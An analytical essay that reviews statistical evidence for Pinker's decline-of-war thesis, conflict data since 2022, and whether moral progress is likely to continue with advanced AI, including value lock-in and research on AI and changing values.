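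In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replies to an essay in which Taleb called the Long Peace a statistical illusion. He says that the statistics in his book are "modest and almost completely descriptive", and that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. He agrees that power laws make averages unreliable. He also allows that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive, so he does not claim that the world is safer overall.

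This is a good defence of his graphs, but it doesn't cover the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is a claim that the underlying risk has changed. He has better evidence for that claim than the length of the peace. Conscription and military spending as a share of the economy fell, conquest of territory nearly disappeared, and developed states stopped planning wars against each other. Spagat compares this to a losing team that wins four games in a row. The wins could be luck, but anyone predicting the fifth game would want to know that the team had just hired a new coach and several good players.

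### When did the change happen?

Clauset looked for a change in the frequency of large wars after the Second World War. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which put it in the top quarter of the 95 wars he studied. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the date of every war and drawing its size at random from the historical sizes. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the real one. If large wars kept arriving at the postwar pace, it would take about another hundred years to distinguish the lull from chance.

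A simpler calculation suggests the lull was more unusual. At the pre-1940 rate, about ten large wars should have begun between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer is around 5 per cent. The two results differ mainly because Clauset tests whether such a lull would appear anywhere in 181 years, while the simpler calculation covers one particular period. Clauset's test is the right one if people singled out the period only after noticing the peace, but it is too strict if there was an independent reason to expect a change in 1945, such as nuclear weapons or the founding of the United Nations.

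Spagat and van Weezel changed the measure from battle deaths to battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population, and included civil wars. With a break at 1945, the evidence leans towards a decline but is never statistically significant. The three largest wars, the two world wars and the American Civil War, came before the break, which would happen by chance 17 per cent of the time. The fourth largest, the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, began just after it. When they moved the break to 1950, the earlier period also included that war and the Korean War, and so contained the eight largest wars. That would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, and many of their tests became significant.

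Moving the date like this is risky because a period that starts just after the last very large war will look quieter than the one before it, even if nothing has changed. The date proposed in advance, 1945, fails the test. The result also depends on dividing by world population, which can lower the rate without any change in how people behave, as the scaling objection to Pinker's prehistoric figures showed.

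A fairer method has a computer search for the best date, then tests whether chance could produce a break that strong. It shuffles the wars into random order thousands of times, finds the best break in each shuffled series, and compares those breaks with the real one. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård also searched for a date instead of assuming one. They fitted a more flexible distribution to wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found a fall in battle deaths after about 1950. Spagat and van Weezel report that Cunen's team also found a strong candidate in 1965, and that Brennen Fagan and colleagues found evidence for breaks in both 1950 and 1912. The agreement on 1950 gives Pinker some support, but a break in 1912 can't mark the start of a peace because it comes before both world wars.

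### Braumoeller's results

Braumoeller measured how readily states fight by dividing the number of conflicts they start by the number of pairs of states able to fight each other. Dividing by pairs matters because twenty states make 190 pairs, while 190 states make nearly 18,000. He estimated from the data how far each state could reach. Great powers could fight almost anyone, while a weak state could fight its neighbours and perhaps a country some distance offshore. Pinker objected that some uses of force, such as an American ship firing missiles at a country that can't respond, have no chance of becoming wars. Braumoeller then counted only cases in which the other side fought back.

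| Measure | Result since 1816 |
|---|---|
| Conflicts started, per pair of states able to fight | Gradual rise, then a fall of more than half at the end of the Cold War |
| Larger conflicts started, per pair (at least 100 battle deaths or 1,000 troops in combat) | No decline after 1945 or after the Cold War |
| Severity (battle deaths) | No change |
| Intensity (share of combatants' population) | No change |
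| Prevalence (share of world population) | Barely significant fall after 1945 on two tests, none on a third |

Clauset warns that dividing by the number of pairs of states tends to create a false decline, because that number grows much faster than the number of states. Braumoeller found the long rise before 1989 despite this bias, which makes it more striking. However, the early data mostly cover Europe, while the later data cover the world. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, adds that the standard data set, Correlates of War, misses several wars after 1945, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s. Adding them would weaken the case for a decline.

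Braumoeller worried most about escalation. He found no sign that a war starting now is less likely to become enormous than one starting in 1913 or 1939. From the postwar data alone, he estimated that each war has about a 1 in 350 chance of killing more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. Ohio State University's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) puts the chance of at least one such war in the next hundred years at 13 per cent if states keep fighting 50 wars a century. Such a war would kill at least 70 million people.

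Bear Braumoeller attributed the changes he did find in his data on international conflict to international orders, meaning security arrangements that great powers lead and justify by shared principles. One break in the data falls in the early 1850s, when the Concert of Europe collapsed, and another at the end of the Cold War. States within an order seldom fight each other, but conflict between rival orders is common. Conflict may also lead to orders, since states that feel threatened have a reason to form them.

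If Braumoeller is right, peace is poor evidence of moral progress. The Concert of Europe was a group of monarchs who cooperated to suppress liberal revolution, and by his account it kept the peace for most of fifty years. He also found that the Soviet bloc was fairly peaceful internally, under threat of force. Pinker could reply that the European Union keeps the peace without threatening its members, and is better for that reason. But that is a judgement about how the order works, which we can't make by counting wars.

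### What battle deaths leave out

All these tests use battle deaths, because nobody has reliable long-run figures for civilian deaths. The omission can be very large. Spagat and van Weezel give 910,084 recorded deaths for the Korean War, but a full count that included famine might reach five or six million.

Some writers claim that civilians made up about 5 per cent of war deaths in 1900 and 90 per cent by the 1990s, which would mean that counts of battle deaths leave out most of the people killed in modern wars. Pinker rejects this claim, but Mogensen found that the research Pinker relies on undermines the 90 per cent figure without establishing any long-run trend. Civilians were about 40 per cent of the dead in Bosnia and 75 to 83 per cent in Iraq after 2003.

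Better medicine also makes modern war look milder. According to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, armies in 1750 had fewer than two wounded for every soldier killed, and now they have more than six. So a battle that once left 100 dead and 200 wounded might now leave 50 dead and 300 wounded, which is half the deaths but more casualties. Even so, Fazal thinks total casualties have fallen. Braumoeller, who found no fall in deaths, concluded that armies may be trying to kill more people but not succeeding.

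### Wars since 2022

Reiter wrote in 2020 that the world had seen no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. Those seventeen years were the longest such peace since before Napoleon, and he wondered if Pinker had been right but too early. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that peace less than two years later.

The standard annual count comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. *UCDP* (2025) reported 61. Thirteen of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 were between states, compared with two in 2023, and they included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel.

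Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, puts deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians at 76,500, up from 14,200 the year before, mostly because of massacres in Sudan. Conflicts involving a state caused about 153,000 battle deaths, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

By these figures, the New Peace as Pinker described it is over. The 2025 total is 14 times his 2005 benchmark of 17,400 deaths, or about 11 times as high per head. One part of the trend still holds, since fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed fewer people than in any year since 2013. The world is still far less violent than in the 1940s. Battle deaths in 2025 were about 2 per 100,000 people, compared with an average of about 130 per 100,000 a year over the six years of the Second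 World War.

The Long Peace has survived, if it means only that great powers do not fight each other directly. On Braumoeller's figures, the chance of going the eighty years since 1945 without a systemic war has fallen to 20 per cent. At the rate of 1816 to 1945, the chance of at most one war between great powers in that time is about 4 per cent. The case against luck has therefore grown a little stronger, even though other kinds of war have returned.

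None of the tests described above includes the war in Ukraine, because Clauset's data end in 2003 and Spagat and van Weezel's end in 2007. The war's deaths in 2025 alone were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. But one large war between states in 22 years is compatible with both the postwar pace, which predicts about two, and the older pace, which predicts three or four.

The war in Ukraine weakens Pinker's non-statistical evidence more than it weakens the statistical case. He cited the near disappearance of conquest as a reason to think the peace was more than luck, and gave a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of a war that had become less likely.

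## Does the record support expecting further moral progress in a future with advanced AI?

Some of the declines in violence may be due more to policing, trade or fear than to better values. That matters for a forecast because advanced AI could change the circumstances that kept people peaceful.

### Behaviour and values

Suppose two countries keep the peace because each needs the other's goods. If automation lets one of them make everything at home, it loses that reason for restraint, but the peace may last if its citizens also think it wrong to kill foreigners. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) applies this point to rights, which governments may have extended partly to enlarge the labour supply. He adds that people's stated values seem to have improved along with their behaviour, and that values may be more durable.

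The best evidence that values changed comes from cases where people gave something up. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slaveholders £20 million, about two-fifths of the government's annual spending. Self-interest doesn't easily explain why taxpayers accepted the expense. But concern for the people who had been enslaved was still limited, since they received no compensation.

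Many other countries abolished slavery under British pressure, as Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). But people who are forced to change their behaviour can later change their beliefs too. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

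Pinker's explanation for moral progress is that reasoning widens concern. In a passage that Why Evolution Is True quotes, Pinker and Tupy list Enlightenment arguments that they think became the foundation of civilised society, including Montesquieu's against slavery, Beccaria's against judicial torture, and Bentham's against cruelty to animals and the persecution of homosexuals. The dates only partly fit this account. Montesquieu wrote 85 years before Britain's act abolishing slavery, but Prussia had abolished torture by 1754, ten years before Beccaria's book appeared. Bentham never published his essay on homosexuality, and sex between men remained a crime in England until 1967. Evidently a good argument can exist for a long time without changing much, so something else must also affect when people act on it.

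Cultural evolution is one possible explanation for moral progress. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that societies have mechanisms that push them towards moral improvement when the right institutions are in place. Roughly, norms that help people cooperate tend to survive and spread, even if nobody adopted them for good reasons. This would explain why progress looks cumulative, but it also limits how much further progress we can expect. Selection favours whatever helps a society succeed, so it will favour kindness to workers and trading partners more reliably than kindness to beings who have nothing to offer.

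### Pinker in the debate about human survival

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, have used Pinker's books to help judge the value of human survival. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite *The Better Angels of Our Nature* for the claim that violence is declining and cooperation increasing, one of several trends that lead them to expect human lives to improve. They also note that happiness has risen little, if at all, in recent times.

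That citation supports only a small part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case. When they extrapolate from the present to a future in which humanity settles other planets, the result depends mostly on animals. It is positive if they weight each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a millionth of a person under the first method and a thousandth under the second, so under the second, vast numbers of small, suffering wild animals can outweigh happy humans. Even if Pinker is right about violence among people, that wouldn't settle which method to use. Their overall conclusion also rests on other arguments, including the expectation that future people will seldom value the very things we think are bad.

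Anthis puts historical progress first in his list of reasons to think human expansion would be good, and names Pinker as the argument's most famous defender. He says the past trend is a better guide than abstract argument when we don't know why something happened. But he also says that the progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings, and that many people in the past would have disliked how morality later changed. He scored all the arguments on his list and combined the scores in several ways. The total was strongly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. He warns readers not to trust these numbers much.

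Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* uses Pinker's thesis to contrast a world in which violence keeps declining towards zero with one in which human anger keeps causing massacres and world wars. Narrowly preventing a nuclear war would be some evidence that we live in the second world, whose future may be worth less.

Suppose half of all possible worlds are peaceful, with futures worth 100, and half are violent, with futures worth −50. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind, so deflecting one saves a future worth 25 on average. If nuclear war is nine times as likely in violent worlds, then nine in ten of the worlds saved by preventing it are violent, and the average future saved is worth −35. But if violent futures are worth 20 instead of −50, that average rises to 28. The argument therefore depends on whether a violent future would be worse than none, which Pinker's data cannot show.

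One commenter objected that Pinker credits the decline in violence to changes in society, not to a peaceful human nature. On that view, a narrowly avoided catastrophe is evidence about the institutions of the time, which later generations can improve. Another pointed out that some catastrophes would be accidents, which are little evidence of how violent people are. Both replies make a near miss weaker evidence that the future will be bad.

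### Why the trend might not continue

Forethought asks whether most people with power would eventually find the right moral views and act on them. It accepts that views on slavery, democracy and women have improved, but doubts that this is strong evidence about the future.

One reason the record may not support expecting further progress is that we judge the past by values that history gave us. Suppose moral values wandered at random, moving an average squared distance of 1 each century. Values from nine centuries ago would be at an average squared distance of 9 from ours, those from four centuries ago at 4, and last century's at 1. Anyone judging by present values would see nine centuries of steady improvement. But the next century's values would be at an average squared distance of 1 from ours, so by our standards things would start getting worse.

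This objection is weaker where the victims made the same judgement at the time. Enslaved people ran away, for example, and understanding why doesn't require modern values. The objection is stronger where no victim complained. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of the shift to small families. If American women had continued to average at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people, so someone who thinks it good to create more happy lives could see the shift as an enormous loss.

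Liberal values may also have spread by luck. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The contrary view is that moral trends follow wealth. Richer societies are generally more accepting of gay people and have explicit policies against slavery and torture, a pattern that is hard to explain by one country's luck. But communism took hold in Russia and China while both were very poor, and for a time both countries were ahead of the United States in gender equality. Wealth may predict the direction of moral change over centuries, but not large departures from it that last for decades.

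If liberal societies prospered because they made good use of free and educated workers, they could lose that advantage when AI does the work. The treatment of children suggests that societies can also protect people who aren't economically useful. Rich countries took children out of factories and, during the Rights Revolutions, gave them more protection from violence, although they no longer earned anything. But children have parents who vote, and they grow up to be workers. If human labour loses its value, adults will need protection that doesn't depend on their usefulness, and there are few historical cases to show whether they would get it.

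### Factory farming as a test

Forethought's most convincing objection is that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which farmed animals can't do. Digital minds (conscious computer programs, if such things are possible) might be able to speak, but their makers could design them never to complain.

Factory farming shows what can happen to beings who cannot organise. It did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, between eight and nine for every person alive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that meat consumption per person has grown for more than fifty years, so population growth alone does not explain the increase. The trend looks bad even per person, the measure Pinker prefers.

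Factory farming is also a problem for the theory that reason widens concern, because Bentham made his case against cruelty to animals more than a century before the first factory farm. The rise of vegetarianism and the decline of hunting, which Pinker counts as progress, suggest that some people have accepted the argument. But over the same period, the number of animals living in conditions that would have appalled Bentham rose from none to billions.

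A defender of Pinker could answer that moral change is slow and factory farming is recent. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before any large movement opposed it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think animal farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or end, because concern for animals will grow and meat substitutes will become cheaper to produce.

If people stop eating animals because they come to think that animals matter, that is moral progress. If they switch because meat grown in a laboratory is cheaper and tastes as good, the animals benefit just as much, but people's values may be the same as before. A ban on meat from animals might follow once nobody had to give anything up for it. That would help chickens, but it would do little for a digital mind whose work had no cheaper substitute.

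Optimists can also reply that much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, which AI advisers could correct. They might, for example, establish what a chicken feels. Forethought agrees that AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human, but doubts that people will act on its advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose their AI advisers the same way.

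Wealth might help too, since a very rich person can satisfy every selfish wish and still have plenty left for others. So far, though, the rich have given away only a small share of what they could. Forethought estimates that billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion they could draw from their fortunes without reducing them. The history of meat is also discouraging, because people ate more of it as they grew richer. A third hope is that altruists will gain influence by saving more than selfish people do, but patient people can also have bad values, and the big decisions may come before the savings have had time to grow.

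These replies make it plausible that factory farming will end. They give weaker support to a general forecast of moral progress, because ending one wrongful practice may depend on having a cheap substitute for it, and the next may not have one.

### If someone can make values permanent

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes so entrenched that it prevents later moral change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could bring it about. The government would write a constitution, train an AI to understand and enforce it, and give that AI control of the police and army. The government would also store copies of the AI in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

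Lock-in could also happen without a dictator, even if everyone involved meant well. Pinker's optimism rests partly on young people being more tolerant than the elders they gradually replace. If people stop dying of old age, that replacement will slow. If parents and companies can choose the values of the children and AI systems they create, the young may no longer differ from the old. A cause of past progress could then disappear.

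How to respond depends on how robust moral progress is. If good values tend to prevail given time, the priority is to keep values open to change. Governments would avoid permanent commitments, limit how long any AI-enforced treaty lasts, and leave later generations free to correct their decisions. Some longtermists have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would delay irreversible steps until it understood its values better.

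If moral progress is fragile, a long reflection is not enough to secure it. A movement like China's Cultural Revolution could arise during that period, abandon the delay and build its own values into a powerful AI. Such movements ended in the past and longer trends resumed, but one with a powerful AI might never end. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put little weight on leaving decisions to our descendants for a similar reason. They expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious people, who would make worse decisions than we would.

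Someone who thinks moral progress is fragile has a reason to make some protections, such as a ban on slavery, permanent now. But zealots use the same reasoning to justify making their own values permanent. The case for permanence is strongest for protections that the victims themselves would demand, and much weaker for contested ideas about how people should live.

### Building moral change into AI

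Some researchers have tried to deal with lock-in by teaching AI systems how values change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained language models to represent each of nine centuries. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to moral questions. They then set three tasks. The first requires an AI to keep up with values as they change, and the second requires it to anticipate later values. The third simulates an AI and humans influencing each other's values and measures where the simulated humans' values end up.

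The scoring of the second and third tasks favours later centuries. For each century, it takes the closest match between the values under test and those of that century or any later one, and adds up the results. A match with the twenty-first century can therefore count in all nine terms, while a match with the thirteenth can count in only one. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. They make none about its content, since nobody told the system that slavery is wrong, but the scoring counts later values as better. If history had moved towards slavery, an AI that anticipated the change would have scored well.

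Qiu and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that past trends predict the next century's values. They compared training an AI on current values with training it on values projected from past trends. The forecasting approach anticipated later values better with one training technique and slightly worse with the other. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Nearly all the documents are in English, and the models captured historical values only to a limited extent. Extrapolation also has trouble with new moral ideas, which seem to have driven much of past progress.

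Later work has focused on how AI might stop values from changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult an AI that learns from them. Each user treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what the user told it, so everyone counts the same evidence twice. The group becomes confident of a false belief when the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in them and by their trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough.

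Evidence from real conversations is mixed. The variety of ideas in users' messages to ChatGPT fell after some new versions came out, as the hypothesis predicts, but in some cases it rose over time. The mathematical model also concerns questions with a true answer, so applying it to moral values requires further argument.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider personal assistants that learn their users' values. In their model, the values that suit a society drift at a speed v, and people adapt to them at a rate w. Each assistant pulls its user back towards a record of the user's past values with strength α, and updates that record at a rate λ. In the long run the user lags behind by

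(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With the standard settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence lags behind the ideal values by 20 times the distance those values move in one step. An influence of α = 0.1 doubles the lag to 40, and α = 0.5 raises it to 120. If institutions also follow public opinion, the whole society changes more slowly.

In the model, the values suited to current conditions are always the best ones to have, whether or not values improve over time, so falling behind them is always a loss. But an assistant that kept a German user in 1935 attached to the values of 1925 might have done some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They propose that an assistant hold its user less firmly to old values when the user has fallen behind, but it could do that safely only if it knew which changes were worth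 catching up with.
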